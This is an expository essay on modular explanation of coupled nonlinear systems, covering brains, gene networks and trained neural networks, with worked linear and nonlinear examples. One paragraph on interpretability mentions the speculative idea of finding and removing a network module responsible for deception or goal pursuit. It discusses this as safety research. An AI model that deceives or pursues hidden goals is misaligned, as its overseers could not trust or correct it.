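# Modular Explanations of Interconnected Nonlinear Systems, from Brains to Trained Neural Networks

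## The four claims behind a modular explanation

A modular explanation accounts for what a complex system does by dividing it into parts, assigning each part a function, and describing how the parts together produce its behaviour. Biologists have used this method since the 18th century, and neuroscientists use it to explain much of the brain. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a core assumption of cognitive science is that human mental capacities depend on a system of distinct components. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained artificial neural networks compute, have also adopted the method.

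The assumption can be wrong. *Discovering Complexity* (Bechtel and Richardson, 1993), a philosophical study of the method, examines where it is useful and how it fails when natural systems lack separable, hierarchically ordered parts. Brains and trained networks are hard cases because their parts connect densely, feed back on one another and respond nonlinearly. The assumption also combines four claims that have different origins and can fail separately.

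### Two examples

Neurons are cells that collect signals from other neurons and send out electrical pulses when those signals are strong enough. They carry signals from the eye to the visual cortex at the back of the brain, and from there to areas that seem to specialise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) names area MT as a candidate for where the brain detects motion, and area V4 as a candidate for colour. Brain damage can stop one patient from seeing motion and another from seeing colour while leaving their minds otherwise normal. The modular explanation of motion and colour vision is that MT works out motion from the signals it receives from earlier areas, V4 does the same for colour, and both pass their results to later areas that recognise, decide and act.

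Anyone who accepts this explanation has accepted four things:

- Decomposability: a researcher can explain the system's behaviour by studying its parts separately and then combining the findings.
- Independent modulation: one part or function can grow stronger, weaken or disappear without a change in the others, as when motion goes and colour stays.
- Locality: an identifiable, bounded place in the system carries out the function.
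- One-directional flow: information passes from earlier to later stages, and later stages do not act back on earlier ones.

Language models contain artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple curve or threshold. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights. Engineers stack neurons in layers, so that one layer's activations become the next layer's inputs. Transformers, the usual design for language models, also have a residual stream and attention heads. The residual stream is a running list of numbers that the model keeps for each token (a word or fragment of a word). Each layer reads from this stream and adds its output to it. Each layer also has several attention heads, which carry information from one token's stream to another's.

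Suppose a text contains "Mr Okafor" and, a few lines later, "Mr" again. Many language models will predict "Okafor" as the next word. Interpretability researchers explain this with two attention heads. A head in an early layer adds to each token's stream a record of the token just before it, so the stream at "Okafor" shows that "Mr" preceded it. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, matches the new "Mr" to that record and copies "Okafor" forward as the prediction.

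This account also contains all four claims. The first is that a researcher can understand the two heads one at a time. The second is that switching off the induction head should stop the copying and leave the model's grammar intact. The third is that the copying happens in those heads rather than throughout the network. The fourth is that information passes only from the early head to the later one. A transformer's design guarantees this one-way flow during a single prediction, because each layer adds only to what later layers read, but nothing comparable guarantees it in a brain.

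### Decomposability

The usable form of this claim comes from Herbert Simon, the economist and cognitive scientist. As Ylikoski summarizes it in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, Simon called a system nearly decomposable when interactions within subsystems do more to determine the properties of the components than interactions between subsystems do. Simon gave the condition a mathematical form. Working scientists took it as permission to study one subsystem at a time and combine the results afterwards. Ylikoski writes that this can succeed only if the job of each component is intelligible in isolation.

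The parts need not combine by simple addition. In a nonlinear system, the effect of two changes together differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, a neuron with a threshold of 10 stays silent if only one of two inputs rises from 0 to 6, but fires if both do. That neuron is still easy to describe. Decomposability fails when studying a part alone, however thoroughly, would not reveal how it behaves when reconnected to its neighbours.

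A failed prediction would count against the claim. To test it, a researcher records how each part responds on its own to the inputs it would receive in the working system, combines those descriptions according to the wiring, and compares the resulting prediction with the intact system's behavior. If the two differ by more than measurement error, and better descriptions of the parts do not close the gap, that division of the system is wrong.

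A failure counts only against the division the researcher tried, though. On Ylikoski's account, she concludes that she divided the system in the wrong place or not finely enough, and she tries again. He regards such failures as more informative than successes, and this seems a sensible way to do research, given the method's record in biochemistry, cell biology and genetics. But it is a weak test of decomposability in general, because no single failure counts against the general claim. Ylikoski grants that the assumption would come into doubt if attempts to decompose the mind "fail again and again", but he doesn't say how many failures that would take. The test becomes much stricter if the researcher chooses in advance the division and the error she will tolerate.

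### Independent modulation

The psychologist Saul Sternberg made this claim the definition of a module. In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (2001), he counts two parts of a mental process as modules if and only if each can change without the other. As evidence, he asks for "selective influence", which means that an experimenter finds one factor, F, that changes part A but not part B, and another factor, G, that changes B but not A.

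Sternberg's best-known illustration comes from signal detection theory. A person watches for a faint signal and reports when it appears. The experimenter uses the rates of correct reports and false alarms to calculate two numbers, one for how well the person can tell signal from no signal and one for how ready the person is to say yes. If sensing and deciding are separate modules, a dimmer signal should change only the first number, and a change in the rewards for each kind of answer should change only the second. In the real data Sternberg works through, from pigeons judging brightness, modularity is only approximate, and even that requires controlling the ratio of rewards.

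A spillover, in which the factor that was supposed to change only A also changes B, refutes the claim. Sternberg adds that the invariance must hold at every level of the other factor within a reasonable range, which matters a good deal for nonlinear systems. An intervention that appears to change only A at a low dose but also changes B at a high dose does not pass the test.

Sternberg's definition can also be met when no part can be changed alone. He describes a process with three parts in which factor F changes A and B, G changes B and C, and H changes A and C. Every pair of parts passes the test, because one factor changes the first but not the second, and another changes the second but not the first. But none of the available factors changes only one part. Someone who wants to remove a single function and keep everything else therefore needs a stronger criterion than his.

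Often the experimenter has just one measurement, such as response time, to which both parts contribute. Sternberg's additive-factor method then assumes a rule for how the contributions combine, in this case response time = u(F) + v(G), and looks for effects of F and G that add up without interacting. Henson's *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011), a reply to Sternberg's *Modular processes in mind and brain* (2011), shows that this pattern does not establish two modules. In his example, people judged whether a number, shown as a numeral or a word, was larger or smaller than a target that was a small, medium or large distance away. Format and distance had additive effects on response time, which suggests one process for reading the number and another for comparing it. But a single process would produce the same data if it responded to one underlying quantity, E = pF + qG, and response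 time rose in proportion to E. Henson adds that a single nonlinear process can even produce a cross-over, where the effect of F reverses with the level of G.

As a remedy, he proposes a second measurement. Suppose a factor has three levels. Both measurements rise from the first level to the second, but from the second to the third, one rises and the other falls. A single process cannot produce this pattern if each measurement only ever rises, or only ever falls, as the output of that process increases. Brain imaging therefore offers a stronger test than timing alone, because it records many places at once.

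### Locality

Bechtel and Richardson use "localization" to mean assigning a particular function to a particular structure. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, traces how such assignments usually develop. In 1861 Paul Broca attributed a whole ability, articulate speech, to one area of the frontal cortex. In 1874 Carl Wernicke divided language into several component tasks and assigned them to different areas.

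The modern version of localization requires little. According to Ylikoski, the region need not be continuous or serve only one function, and processing need not run in a straight line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stronger version, in which the circuitry is relatively circumscribed, though perhaps scattered, and serves only one system. If the parts can be both scattered and shared, nearly all that remains of the claim is that they are "bounded", meaning that most of the system does not do the job.

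Researchers usually test locality by ablation, which means removing a component, or replacing its activity with a neutral value, and seeing what changes. It is evidence against locality if ablations almost anywhere impair the function, and the impairment depends on how much is removed but hardly at all on which parts. Even if ablating one particular component abolishes the function, that component may not perform it. Cutting the optic nerve abolishes colour vision, for example, but the optic nerve doesn't compute colour.

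For this reason neuropsychologists put more trust in a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs only function A and damage to another part impairs only function B. The patients who lose motion and those who lose colour are an example. But a double dissociation doesn't prove that the brain has two separate pathways. Bechtel cites work by David Plaut and colleagues in which a single artificial network for reading words produced double dissociations when damaged in different ways. He thinks this was possible because different portions of the network did different work. If he is right, a double dissociation is still evidence of some division of labour.

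### One-directional flow

Psychologists have described the mind as a sequence of stages at least since 1868, when the Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders split reaction time into successive mental operations. The philosopher Jerry Fodor described a larger sequence, in which sense organs convert light or sound into usable signals, input systems turn these into hypotheses about nearby objects, central systems form beliefs, and further systems produce behaviour. According to Bechtel, researchers who explain a task by dividing it among several brain areas generally start by assuming such a sequence and find the feedback later.

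The regions of the visual system are heavily interconnected. Bechtel describes Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen's 1991 map of the macaque brain, which has 32 visual regions and roughly 300 sets of connections between them. That is about a third of all possible connections, and the vast majority run in both directions. Neuroscientists call such wiring recurrent because it contains loops, so a part's output can return to influence it. The returning fibres start and end in different layers of the cortex from the forward ones, which Bechtel takes as a sign that they do a different job.

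Wiring alone does not show whether signals flow in only one direction, since a connection may carry little during a given task. The decisive test is to hold the stimulus constant, change the activity of a later area, and record from an earlier one. Any change in the earlier area refutes one-directional flow for that task. Evidence from behaviour is suggestive but less direct. People who hear "The \*eel is on the axle", with the first sound of the noun missing, fill in "wheel"; if the sentence ends in "orange", they fill in "peel". The deciding word comes last, so meaning has affected how they hear an earlier sound. It is unclear where in the brain this happens, because a late stage might reinterpret the sound without affecting the hearing areas.

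### How the claims come apart

Two of the four claims hold for James Watt's steam engine governor, which Bechtel discusses, and the other two don't. As the flywheel turns faster, a pair of hinged arms swings outwards and a linkage begins to close the steam valve, which slows the wheel. Each part has its own location and function, and an engineer can explain the whole from the parts. But the parts influence one another in a circle, and altering the valve on a running engine also alters the speed of the wheel and the angle of the arms.

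A function can also be spread across every neuron and still be removed without disturbing other functions. For example, four artificial neurons might carry two features. Feature A raises all four activations by the same amount, while feature B raises neurons 1 and 3 and lowers neurons 2 and 4 by the same amount. Subtracting the average activation from each neuron deletes A. This may change all four activations, but B survives intact because it is read only from the difference between the two pairs. Ablating neuron 1, by contrast, disturbs both features. Independent modulation therefore holds here even though locality fails at the level of neurons.

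Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activations, and a set of such directions spans a subspace. Directions at right angles do not interfere with each other, but four neurons have room for only four of them. Many trained networks appear to store more features than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. If two neurons store three features, with their directions 120 degrees apart, deleting one unit of any feature shifts the reading of each of the others by half a unit, so this method can no longer remove a feature cleanly.

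One-directional flow does not guarantee separable parts either. A hash function, which produces a short fingerprint of a file, can process its data through a fixed series of steps with no loops. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the fingerprint. An engineer can describe every step, but no part of the function is responsible for a recognisable part of the fingerprint.

Other feedforward systems do divide into separable parts, so the direction of flow doesn't settle whether a system has them. Bechtel describes a 1991 program by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto in which three feedforward networks competed to report either the identity or the position of a letter. A fourth network selected which of the three would respond. During training, a network with no intermediate layer took over the position task and a network with one took over the identity task,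 though nobody had assigned them.

Henson also distinguishes processes from the "processors" that carry them out. Two separate processes may run in the same piece of tissue, and one process may run in two pieces. Showing that two mental operations vary independently therefore does not show that they happen in different places.

### Other meanings of "module"

Much of the literature on modules concerns a narrower idea. Fodor (1983), in *Modularity of Mind*, distinguished the old idea that the mind has distinct faculties from his own thesis about what some of them are like. His modules have most of nine features, including speed, automatic operation and a fixed neural architecture. He treats one feature, encapsulation, as more or less essential. An encapsulated module cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works on its input. Visual illusions are the standard example.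 Two lines of equal length, one with inward-pointing arrowheads and one with outward-pointing arrowheads, still look unequal to a person who has just measured them. Fodor thought that perception and language were encapsulated but reasoning was not.

Encapsulation restricts what information a part can receive, whereas independent modulation concerns what else changes when someone interferes with that part. Losing a brain area that constantly receives signals from the rest of the brain may still leave other abilities intact. Sternberg therefore calls Fodor's concept narrower than his own, and Bechtel insists that the components of a mechanism, which routinely influence one another, are not Fodor's modules. So evidence against encapsulation, such as the "wheel" and "peel" result, does not weaken most of the four claims. Evolutionary psychologists use "module" in yet another sense, for any mental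 system that natural selection shaped to do a particular job.

Network scientists define a module as a group of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak ones to the outside. This definition resembles Simon's condition, and an algorithm can find such groups without any knowledge of what the neurons do. The groups need not match functions, because a tightly wired group may serve several functions or share one function with other groups.

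### Why interpretability researchers care

One argument in AI safety is that people may come to understand artificial networks much as they have come to understand brains. Both learn, and both represent things across very large numbers of units, so knowledge of brains is a reasonable starting point for studying networks. Neuroscientists have tied language, memory and emotion to particular brain regions. Knowing the region seldom reveals how a skill works, but it makes follow-up research much easier. If training produces modules that nobody designed inside a single network (emergent modularity), interpretability researchers could make similar progress with fairly crude tools.

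Beyond mapping a network's modules, researchers might find the one responsible for deception, or for the pursuit of goals, set its weights to zero, and then retrain the network to recover any useful skills it lost. They might also deliberately train a system to misbehave in some limited way, so that the misbehaviour gathers in a module that engineers can remove. Proponents call these ideas speculative. The plan depends on locality, because someone has to find the weights, and even more on independent modulation, because the rest of the network has to keep working without them. Evidence on whether networks have suitable modules was mixed when the argument appeared. Researchers had found small circuits with recognisable functions, but also single neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

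Critics doubt the comparison with brains that the argument starts from. Two systems can have a lot in common and still need different methods to explain them, and predicting that networks will resemble brains, except where there is reason to think otherwise, rules out little. Unlike neuroscientists, interpretability researchers can read every weight, rerun the same input as often as they like, and calculate how the output depends on any internal number. This access could make modules easier to find, or make it possible to understand a network without them. But it does not make a module removable, and retraining a network after cutting out a module might bring back the unwanted skill along with the useful ones.

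## What mathematics says about dividing coupled systems

Changing one part of a system without affecting the rest requires knowing how strongly the parts influence one another. Researchers need experiments to learn this about a brain, but they can calculate it exactly for a system of two or three parts with known connections. These small systems show how misleading wiring can be as a guide to influence.

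### The Simon and Ando result

Simon's idea of near-decomposability rests on a theorem that he and the economist Albert Ando published in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961). They represented a system's connections as a matrix, a square table in which each number gives the effect of one variable on another. They then grouped the variables into blocks and let the effects between blocks approach zero. Such a system behaves like two simpler systems added together. One consists of the blocks running independently and accounts for the short run. The other has a single variable for each block, such as an average, and describes how the blocks affect one another over the long run.

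Simon's illustration was a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. For every degree of difference, a cubicle's temperature changes by 1 degree an hour through the partition and by 0.01 degrees an hour through the wall to the next room. The cubicles start at 26 and 18 degrees in one room and at 16 and 12 degrees in the other. After two hours, the cubicles within each room are less than 0.2 degrees apart, but the room averages, which began 8 degrees apart, still differ by 7.7. The averages take a week to come within 0.3 degrees of each other.

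For the first two hours, a researcher can study each room on its own. After that, she needs only one thermometer per room, but she has to account for the heat passing through the wall, which causes nearly all the remaining change. Weak coupling delays the influence of one block on another and simplifies its form, but the influence remains in the long run.

The theorem also applies to processes that jump at random between states. *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) proves a version in which jumps within a block are more likely than jumps between blocks. Fairly soon, the chance of finding the process in a given state of its block stops depending on where in the block it started. Much later, the chance of finding it in a given block stops depending on which block it started in.

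Weak coupling between blocks does not by itself make the approximation accurate. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, showed that the error also depends on the blocks themselves, including how strongly the parts within each block are coupled. If the partitions in Simon's building were as thick as the walls, the cubicles in a room would not reach a common temperature before the next room began to affect them, so one thermometer per room would not be enough.

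Simon granted that very few possible matrices meet his condition, but he thought that natural systems often do. He made an exception for the economy. Most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but consumers buy from nearly all of them, so consumption has strong links to almost every block. A transformer is similarly hard to divide into blocks because all its layers share the residual stream.

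Ando and Simon's theorem concerns linear systems. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, obtained similar results for one class of nonlinear equations, but only for their long-run behaviour. Nonlinear systems in general have no such guarantee. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post on Simon's 1962 essay, points out that the essay omits nonlinearity, and that in chaotic systems small initial differences can become large. Suppose a researcher ignores an influence of one part in a billion, and the resulting error grows tenfold every second. After nine seconds, the error is as large as the quantity she wants to predict.

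### Weak wiring and strong influence

Even in a linear system, a weak connection can have a large effect. Take two units, each of which receives some input from outside, plus w times its own activity, plus 0.05 times the activity of the other. If x stands for the two activities, u for the two inputs and W for the matrix of connections, the units settle where x = Wx + u. Solving for x gives

x = (I − W)^(-1) u,

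where I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. Now give the first unit an input of 1 and the second an input of 0.

| | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Response of the driven unit | 2.02 | 13.33 |
| Response of the undriven unit | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| Undriven as a share of driven | 10% | 50% |
| Response of the driven unit after removal of the other | 2.00 | 10.00 |

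The cross-connection is 0.05 in both columns, but it has a larger effect at w = 0.9. At w = 0.5, the undriven unit responds a tenth as much as the driven one, and removing it lowers the driven unit's response by 1%. At w = 0.9, the undriven unit responds half as much as the driven one, and removing it lowers the driven unit's response by 25%.

This happens because a unit with w = 0.9 replaces only 90% of its own activity. A small input therefore raises the unit's activity until the 10% that isn't replaced equals the input, which happens when the activity is ten times the input. The driven unit, at 13.33, sends 0.67 across the weak connection, and the undriven unit amplifies this to 6.67. In general, the undriven unit's response is 0.05/(1 − w) times the driven unit's, and this ratio is the effective coupling between them.

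The system with w = 0.9 has more influence between its parts than the one with w = 0.5, but its weights alone make it look more modular. Each unit's connection to itself is 18 times as strong as its connection to the other unit, against 10 times at w = 0.5. This happens because a stronger self-connection makes each unit settle more slowly, which gives the other unit's influence more time to build up. In Simon's building, by contrast, stronger links within a room make the room settle faster, which helps to separate it from its neighbours. Grouping neurons by connection strength could therefore make a network look more modular than it is.

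The length of the recording also matters. Suppose both units have the same time constant, a measure of how quickly a unit would respond if it had no connections. At w = 0.9, the undriven unit has reached only 2.5% of the driven unit's activity one time constant after the input begins, so the units would look nearly independent in a brief recording. The undriven unit reaches 21% after ten time constants and eventually 50%. At w = 0.95 or above, the activity of both units grows without limit.

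### More drive, less activity

Brain circuits contain excitatory neurons, which make other neurons fire more, and inhibitory neurons, which make them fire less. In an inhibition-stabilised circuit, the excitatory neurons excite one another so strongly that their activity would grow out of control without inhibition. According to *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits*, parts of the hippocampus and the cortex may work this way.

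A simple version has one excitatory population, E, and one inhibitory population, I. Let the connection from E to itself be 2, from I to E −2, from E to I 2, and from I to itself −0.5. An experimenter adds one unit of drive to the inhibitory population. If E and I now stand for the changes in activity once the circuit has settled, then

E = 2E − 2I

I = 2E − 0.5I + 1.

The first equation gives E = 2I. Substituting this into the second gives I = 3.5I + 1, so I = −0.4 and E = −0.8. Extra drive to the inhibitory population lowers its activity.

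This result is meaningful only if the circuit settles. If both populations have the same time constant, small disturbances follow dE/dt = E − 2I and dI/dt = 2E − 1.5I, with time in units of that constant. A pair of equations like this is stable if the trace of its matrix (here 1 − 1.5 = −0.5) is negative and the determinant (here −1.5 + 4 = 2.5) is positive. Both conditions hold, so disturbances die away, with some oscillation. Without inhibition, the first equation becomes dE/dt = E, and activity grows exponentially. The circuit also becomes unstable if the inhibitory population's time constant is more than 1.5 times that of the excitatory population.

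When the extra drive arrives, inhibitory activity first rises by about 0.3. This rise suppresses the excitatory cells, which had been supplying much of the inhibitory population's input. After about 1.2 time constants, the lost input outweighs the added drive, and inhibitory activity drops below its starting level.

A researcher who had studied the inhibitory population in isolation would have predicted a rise of 0.67 and got even the direction wrong. She could still explain the whole circuit from its parts, because four connection strengths and one rule for adding them give the right answer. Independent modulation fails because no steady drive to the inhibitory population changes that population alone.

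Whether inhibitory activity rises or falls depends on the excitatory population's connection to itself, which does not involve the inhibitory population. If that connection falls from 2 to 0.5, the same extra drive raises inhibitory activity by 0.11. The direction changes where the connection equals 1, the strength at which the excitatory cells could no longer remain stable on their own. *Control of Inhibition-Stabilized Oscillations in Wilson-Cowan Networks with Homeostatic Plasticity* reports the same reversal in a simulated circuit, where stimulating the inhibitory population lowered its activity with a self-connection of 1.5 and raised it with one of 0.5.

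The response also depends on how many of the inhibitory cells are stimulated, as *Assessing the Role of Inhibition in Stabilizing Neocortical Networks Requires Large-Scale Perturbation* shows. In the circuit above, suppose that the drive reaches half of the inhibitory cells and that all cells respond to the population averages. The activity of the stimulated half rises by 0.3, and that of the other half falls by 0.7. An experimenter who records only the stimulated cells will see the expected increase and miss the decrease in the others. The stimulated cells fall below their starting level only if the drive reaches more than about 71% of the inhibitory cells.

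A paradoxical response does not prove that the local circuit is inhibition-stabilised, although neuroscientists commonly read it that way. *Inter-regional interactions uncouple within-region inhibition stabilization and paradoxical responses* argues that, because of connections between regions, one can occur without the other. Suppose an excitatory population excites itself with strength 0.8, so that it is stable alone. If it also excites a second region with strength 0.5 and receives 0.5 in return, the loop adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, raising the effective self-connection to 1.05. That is enough for a paradoxical response in the first region once inhibition is present, even though part of the cause lies in the second region.

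### Removals that do not add up

Both circuits above are linear. For a nonlinear case, suppose an output depends on two components, a and b. Both have the value 1, and removing a component sets its value to 0.

If a and b are both 1 and the output is max(a, b), the larger of the two, removing either one leaves the output at 1 because the other is still there. Removing both takes the output to zero. An experimenter who ablates one component at a time will conclude that neither matters. This backup resembles self-repair in some language models, where later components partly make up for an ablated one.

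If the output is a × b, it also starts at 1, but removing either component reduces it to 0. The effects of the two separate removals add up to 2, twice the original output. It makes no sense to ask what fraction of the output each component produces, since neither produces any without the other.

An experimenter could average each component's effect over the two orders of removal. With max(a, b), only the second removal lowers the output, by 1, while with a × b only the first does, also by 1. Each component therefore scores 0.5 in either system. These scores add up to the effect of removing both components, but they don't show whether the components can substitute for each other or are both needed. Finding that out requires comparing the joint removal with the two single ones. This is easy for two components, but thirty components have 435 pairs and more than a billion possible combinations.

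Nonlinearity can also reverse an effect as the dose rises. Suppose the excitatory and inhibitory populations in the circuit above start at 4 and 6. Five units of extra drive to the inhibitory cells silence the excitatory cells and lower inhibitory activity to 4. Neurons cannot fire at negative rates, so excitatory activity can fall no further, and each additional unit of drive raises inhibitory activity by 0.67. At eight units, inhibitory activity is back at 6. An experimenter who tried only that dose would find no change in the cells she stimulated, even though she had silenced the excitatory cells. *Inhibition stabilization is a widespread property of cortical networks* reports a reversal of this kind in recordings from cortex, where strong stimulation of inhibitory cells eventually raised their firing.

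### Retroactivity

Diagrams of brains and cells usually show arrows from an earlier part to a later one. Connecting the later part can change how the earlier one behaves, even when the diagram has no arrow back. Del Vecchio, Ninfa and Sontag (2008), in *Modular cell biology*, call this retroactivity. One of their examples is a water tank with an outlet pipe. Attaching a second tank to the pipe changes the pressure at the first tank's outlet, because the second tank's water pushes back. If the pipe between the tanks is much narrower than the second tank's own outlet, the change is small.

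Engineers normally describe a part by an input u, an internal state x and an output y. Del Vecchio and colleagues add two signals that travel the other way. The part sends r back to whatever drives it and receives s from whatever it drives. To describe the part in isolation, they set s to zero. When part 1 drives part 2, part 1's y becomes part 2's u, and part 2's r becomes part 1's s.

They apply this to genes. A transcription factor is a protein that switches genes on or off by binding to sites on DNA. In isolation, the concentration X of free protein follows

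dX/dt = k(t) − δX,

where k(t) is the rate of production and δ the rate of decay. Once the protein has downstream sites to bind to, some of it is always stuck there. Binding takes about a second and production takes minutes, so the sites fill and empty almost at once as X changes, and the equation becomes approximately

dX/dt = (1 − R)(k(t) − δX), with R = 1 / (1 + (1 + X/k_d)² / (p/k_d)).

Here p is the total concentration of binding sites, and k_d is high when binding is weak. R lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the downstream sites slow the protein's response. In the paper's simulation, p is 100 and k_d is 1. When X is also 1, R is about 0.96, so the protein level changes at only 4% of the speed it would have in isolation. With p = 1, it would change at 80% of that speed. Del Vecchio and colleagues worry most about biological clocks. A clock protein times other processes by rising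 and falling, and attaching those processes can weaken its rhythm and shift it in time.

If production is constant, though, X still settles at k/δ whatever the value of R. A researcher who compares only the settled levels before and after the parts are connected will find no difference and may conclude that the upstream part is unaffected. This error comes from looking only at long-run behavior, whereas the error with the two linear units came from recording too briefly. A test of independence therefore has to cover the time scales on which the system operates.

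Loading is only one reason a part behaves differently in different surroundings. *Modular Composition of Gene Transcription Networks* also mentions unknown regulatory links, competition for shared resources, and the burden a new part places on the cell's metabolism and growth. *Retroactivity in the Context of Modularly Structured Biomolecular Systems* calls biological systems "quasi-modular" because their parts are not independent enough to count as modules, but not so connected as to rule modules out.

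### Dynamic and parametric modularity

Biologists disagree about what has to stay constant for a part to count as a module. *Modular decomposition and analysis of biological networks* (Sivakumar, Proulx and Hespanha, 2014) distinguishes two requirements. A part has dynamic modularity if its dynamics stay the same when it joins other parts. It has parametric modularity if its parameters, such as reaction rates, appear in no other part. A system can have dynamic modularity without parametric modularity.

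Their example is a small chemical network in which substance 3 turns into substance 2 at a rate of k₃ times the concentration of substance 3. Suppose a researcher puts each substance in its own module and uses concentrations as the signals between modules. Module 3 must then include k₃ to calculate how fast substance 3 disappears, and module 2 must include it to calculate how fast substance 2 appears, so a mutation that changed this one reaction would alter the internal rules of both. If module 3 instead outputs the rate itself, k₃ appears only in module 3. The two descriptions represent the same chemistry and differ only in the choice of signal.

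Sivakumar and colleagues give rules for dividing networks of simple reactions in this way, and use them to prove that one common network has a single stable equilibrium whatever its reaction rates. Some cuts require a signal in each direction, so the modules need not form a one-way chain. This makes the method widely applicable, but it also means that the word "module" implies less. Their rules allow a network to be divided into any number of modules, up to the number of reacting substances, so finding such a division is no evidence that the system is naturally divided there.

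Parametric modularity is also weaker than independent modulation. Changing k₃ alters only the rules of module 3, but the module's output rate then changes, which changes the amounts of the other substances. Similarly, in the inhibition-stabilised circuit, extra drive to one population changes the activity of both populations while leaving all four connection strengths unchanged. Keeping the rules of the parts fixed may be enough for explaining a system, but removing one behaviour while keeping the rest also requires the activity of the other parts to stay fixed.

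### Systems that only look modular

Parts of a system can respond to different inputs without being separate modules. Parr, Sajid and Friston (2020), in *Modules or Mean-Fields?*, simulated 17 particles that move in a plane under random jolts. Each particle interacts directly with only a few others, and on average they form an X. The simulation has four inputs, which they treated as different senses. When they changed the upper-right input, the particles there responded and those at the lower left did not. Changing the lower-left input had the reverse effect. Particles nearer the centre responded more slowly and for longer, and the central ones responded to both inputs. A neuroscientist might have described these responses as two specialised sensory streams that meet in a slower area that combines them.

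Mean-field theory, a method from physics, replaces the joint probability of all the parts of a system with a product of separate probabilities, one for each part. Each part then depends on the others only through their averages. Parr and colleagues argue that this factorisation is enough to make a system look modular, and that neuroscientists who speak of modules may be applying mean-field theory without knowing it.

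The product can leave out much of how coupled quantities vary. Suppose two quantities follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, each with a variance of 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. The usual mean-field approximation gets both averages right, but it gives each quantity a variance of 0.19 and the pair a correlation of zero. A researcher who compared only average responses would miss these errors. Parr and colleagues also acknowledge that their equations assume a quadratic energy function, and hold only near the most probable state when the function is more complicated.

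Their example is weaker evidence against modular explanations than it may seem, because they built the system with sparse connections. The arms of the X are therefore somewhat separate, and Simon might have called them nearly decomposable. They say they have not definitively rejected modularity. But the simulation shows that selective responses are weak evidence that a system has parts that compute in isolation and then share their results.

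The best division can also depend on how much data the researcher has. Kolchinsky and Rocha (2011), in *Prediction and Modularity in Dynamical Systems*, studied a network of four on-off nodes. They looked for the division that best predicts the network's next state, if each block is modelled separately. Ignoring the links between blocks causes one kind of error, and estimating too many numbers from too few observations causes another. With N observations the total error is roughly

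(information lost between blocks) + (number of parameters)/(2N).

With almost no data, the best model treats all four nodes separately. After about four observations, the best model puts nodes 1 and 2 in one block and nodes 3 and 4 in another. This division loses 0.5 bits of information and needs 24 parameters, whereas a model of the undivided network loses nothing and needs 240. From about 215 observations on, the 216 extra parameters are worth estimating, and the best model has no modules. Kolchinsky and Rocha rightly regard this sequence as a useful picture of the system at several scales. But since the network stays the same throughout, the sequence also shows that a modular model can be the best one simply because there are too few data to detect the connections.

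### When decomposition works

Before trusting a division, a researcher can check the effective coupling between the parts, which matters more than the strength of any one connection because influence can travel by many routes. In a linear network whose activity doesn't build up too strongly, (I − W)^(-1) equals I + W + W² + W³ + ..., where W² gives the influence along two-step routes, W³ along three-step routes, and so on. If all the senders are active together, a part with a thousand incoming connections of strength 0.001 receives as much input as it would from one connection of strength 1. A densely connected system can therefore have strong effective coupling without any strong connections.

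Separated time scales help if each part settles much faster than the others can affect it. The researcher can then treat a part's neighbours as constant while the part settles, then replace the part with an average. In the building, temperatures within a room even out about 100 times faster than temperatures between rooms. For the two units at w = 0.9, the sum of their activities settles only three times more slowly than the difference between them, so there is little time during which the units are independent.

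Engineers do not have to wait for favourable conditions, because they can build insulation. An amplifier with gain G and feedback K produces an output y = G(u − Ky) + s, where s is the disturbance from whatever it drives. Solving for y gives

y = uG/(1 + KG) + s/(1 + KG).

With K = 1, a gain of 9 lets a tenth of the disturbance through, and a gain of 99 lets a hundredth through. A good insulator must also draw very little from the part that drives it. Del Vecchio and colleagues propose, with support from mathematics and simulations, that a cell could achieve both with a cycle in which enzymes rapidly attach phosphate groups to a protein and remove them again. The insulation comes from strong feedback, so a feedback loop can either increase or reduce the independence of parts.

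In many nonlinear systems, the effects of small perturbations approximately add. If a and b both equal 1, raising either by 1% raises a × b by 1%, and raising both raises it by 2.01%, almost exactly the sum. But the effects on max(a, b) don't add, however small the changes, because raising either component by 1% has the same effect as raising both. Components can also affect each other even when the effects of perturbations add. In the inhibition-stabilised circuit, even the smallest extra drive to the inhibitory population changes both populations. Results from small perturbations are also of little use for predicting the effects of ablation, which is usually a large change.

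Sometimes the parts are coupled only because the researcher chose the wrong variables. *Simplified mechanistic models of gene regulation for analysis and design* shows that retroactivity disappears from the gene example if the output is defined as the total amount of protein rather than the free amount, provided that bound and free protein decay at the same rate and there is no feedback. But the downstream genes still compete for the free protein, so part of the coupling is now among those genes.

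For the two linear units, a change of variables splits their activity into two fully independent parts, the sum and the difference. At w = 0.9, the sum of their activities equals 20 times the sum of their inputs, and the difference equals 6.67 times the difference in their inputs. Adding the same amount to both inputs therefore changes only the sum. As with the features spread over four neurons, each part can be modulated independently but involves more than one unit. No such split exists for the inhibition-stabilised circuit, where disturbances oscillate as they die away and no weighted sum of excitatory and inhibitory activity evolves independently of the rest of the circuit.

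## The philosophical dispute over whether entangled systems can be decomposed

The parts of an inhibition-stabilised circuit and their connections explain what the circuit does, even though studying one part alone gives the wrong prediction. Neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about what to conclude from cases like this. Holists think such failed predictions are a reason to stop explaining brains part by part. Their critics think an explanation can still name parts, as long as it also describes how they interact.

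### From interaction to non-decomposability

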